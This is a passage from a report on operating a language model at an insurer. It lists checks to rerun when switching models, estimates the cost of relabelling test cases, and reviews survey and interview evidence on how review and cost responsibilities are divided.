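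The insurer could use a similar sequence. Before a switch, it should recheck the following:

1. The contract, the price, where the supplier processes data, and whether the legal sign-off still applies.
2. The format of the answers, using the software that will read them.
3. The old prompt on the new model, before anyone rewrites it.
4. Accuracy on the same test cases with both models, with several runs of each. The analyst should read every case that became worse.
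5. How often the model declines to answer or reports that the evidence is inconclusive.
6. The confidence threshold, and how many complaints a month would fall below it.
7. The style and omissions of drafted letters, with people reading a sample.
8. The model judge, which should stay the same during the comparison. If both change together, nobody can tell which one moved the scores.
9. Tokens and seconds per complaint, not only the price per token.

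After the switch, the insurer should also start its audit record again, because the earlier samples describe the old model.

The cost of checking a new model depends on how the analysts produced their existing labels. If they labelled 500 complaints without seeing any model's answer, the insurer can reuse those labels, and running the new model on the complaints costs a few dollars. If the insurer has only labels from ordinary review, it needs a new set of 500, which takes 100 hours and costs $2,000 at two six-minute judgements per complaint. Switching to a model at a tenth of the price would save $63 a month, so the savings would take almost three years to cover the cost of the new labels.

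### Direct evidence on dividing the work

No published study seems to have compared organisations that separate checking from decisions on cost and suppliers with organisations that combine them. The closest evidence comes from surveys and interviews on other questions.

McKinsey's 2026 survey compared 92 "high performers" with 1,429 others and found that the high performers were more likely to have determined how and when outputs need human validation, and to manage the costs of AI actively. McKinsey defines high performers as respondents who attribute at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant.

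This doesn't show that defining human validation makes companies more profitable. The same people reported both the practice and the profit, and anyone pleased with their company's AI programme may describe both generously. High performers also spent more on AI and had more committed leaders, either of which could explain the results. Success could also have come first and paid for better procedures. Profit is a poor measure of oversight anyway, as the missed refunds show. At most, the survey suggests that controlling costs and planning human review can go together, but it had no question about whether the same people did both.

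Guidance on roles is easier to find than evidence about them. The FinOps Foundation describes what senior leaders, finance staff and FinOps leads should each contribute to estimates of AI costs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends that organisations write down an operator's authority, responsibilities and place in the hierarchy. At the insurer, such a record would show who may overrule an answer, but not whether a different arrangement would catch more errors.

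In interviews for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers described debating whether a proposed use of a language model fitted how responsibilities were already divided. Sometimes they redesigned the system or the process to make it fit. When roles remained unclear, teams often dropped the plan, even if they expected the model to perform well. This suggests that unclear responsibility can stop a project before anyone reviews an output. However, the interviews mainly covered the division of roles between people and models, not between analysts and managers.

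Studies of practitioners tend to leave out the people who control the money. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, but had no separate group for finance or procurement. Szymanski and colleagues say that little is known about how organisational factors affect how teams evaluate their systems and involve experts. Their own study of one university team, in which developers ended up doing the experts' grading, is still the best direct evidence on how a team divides the work.
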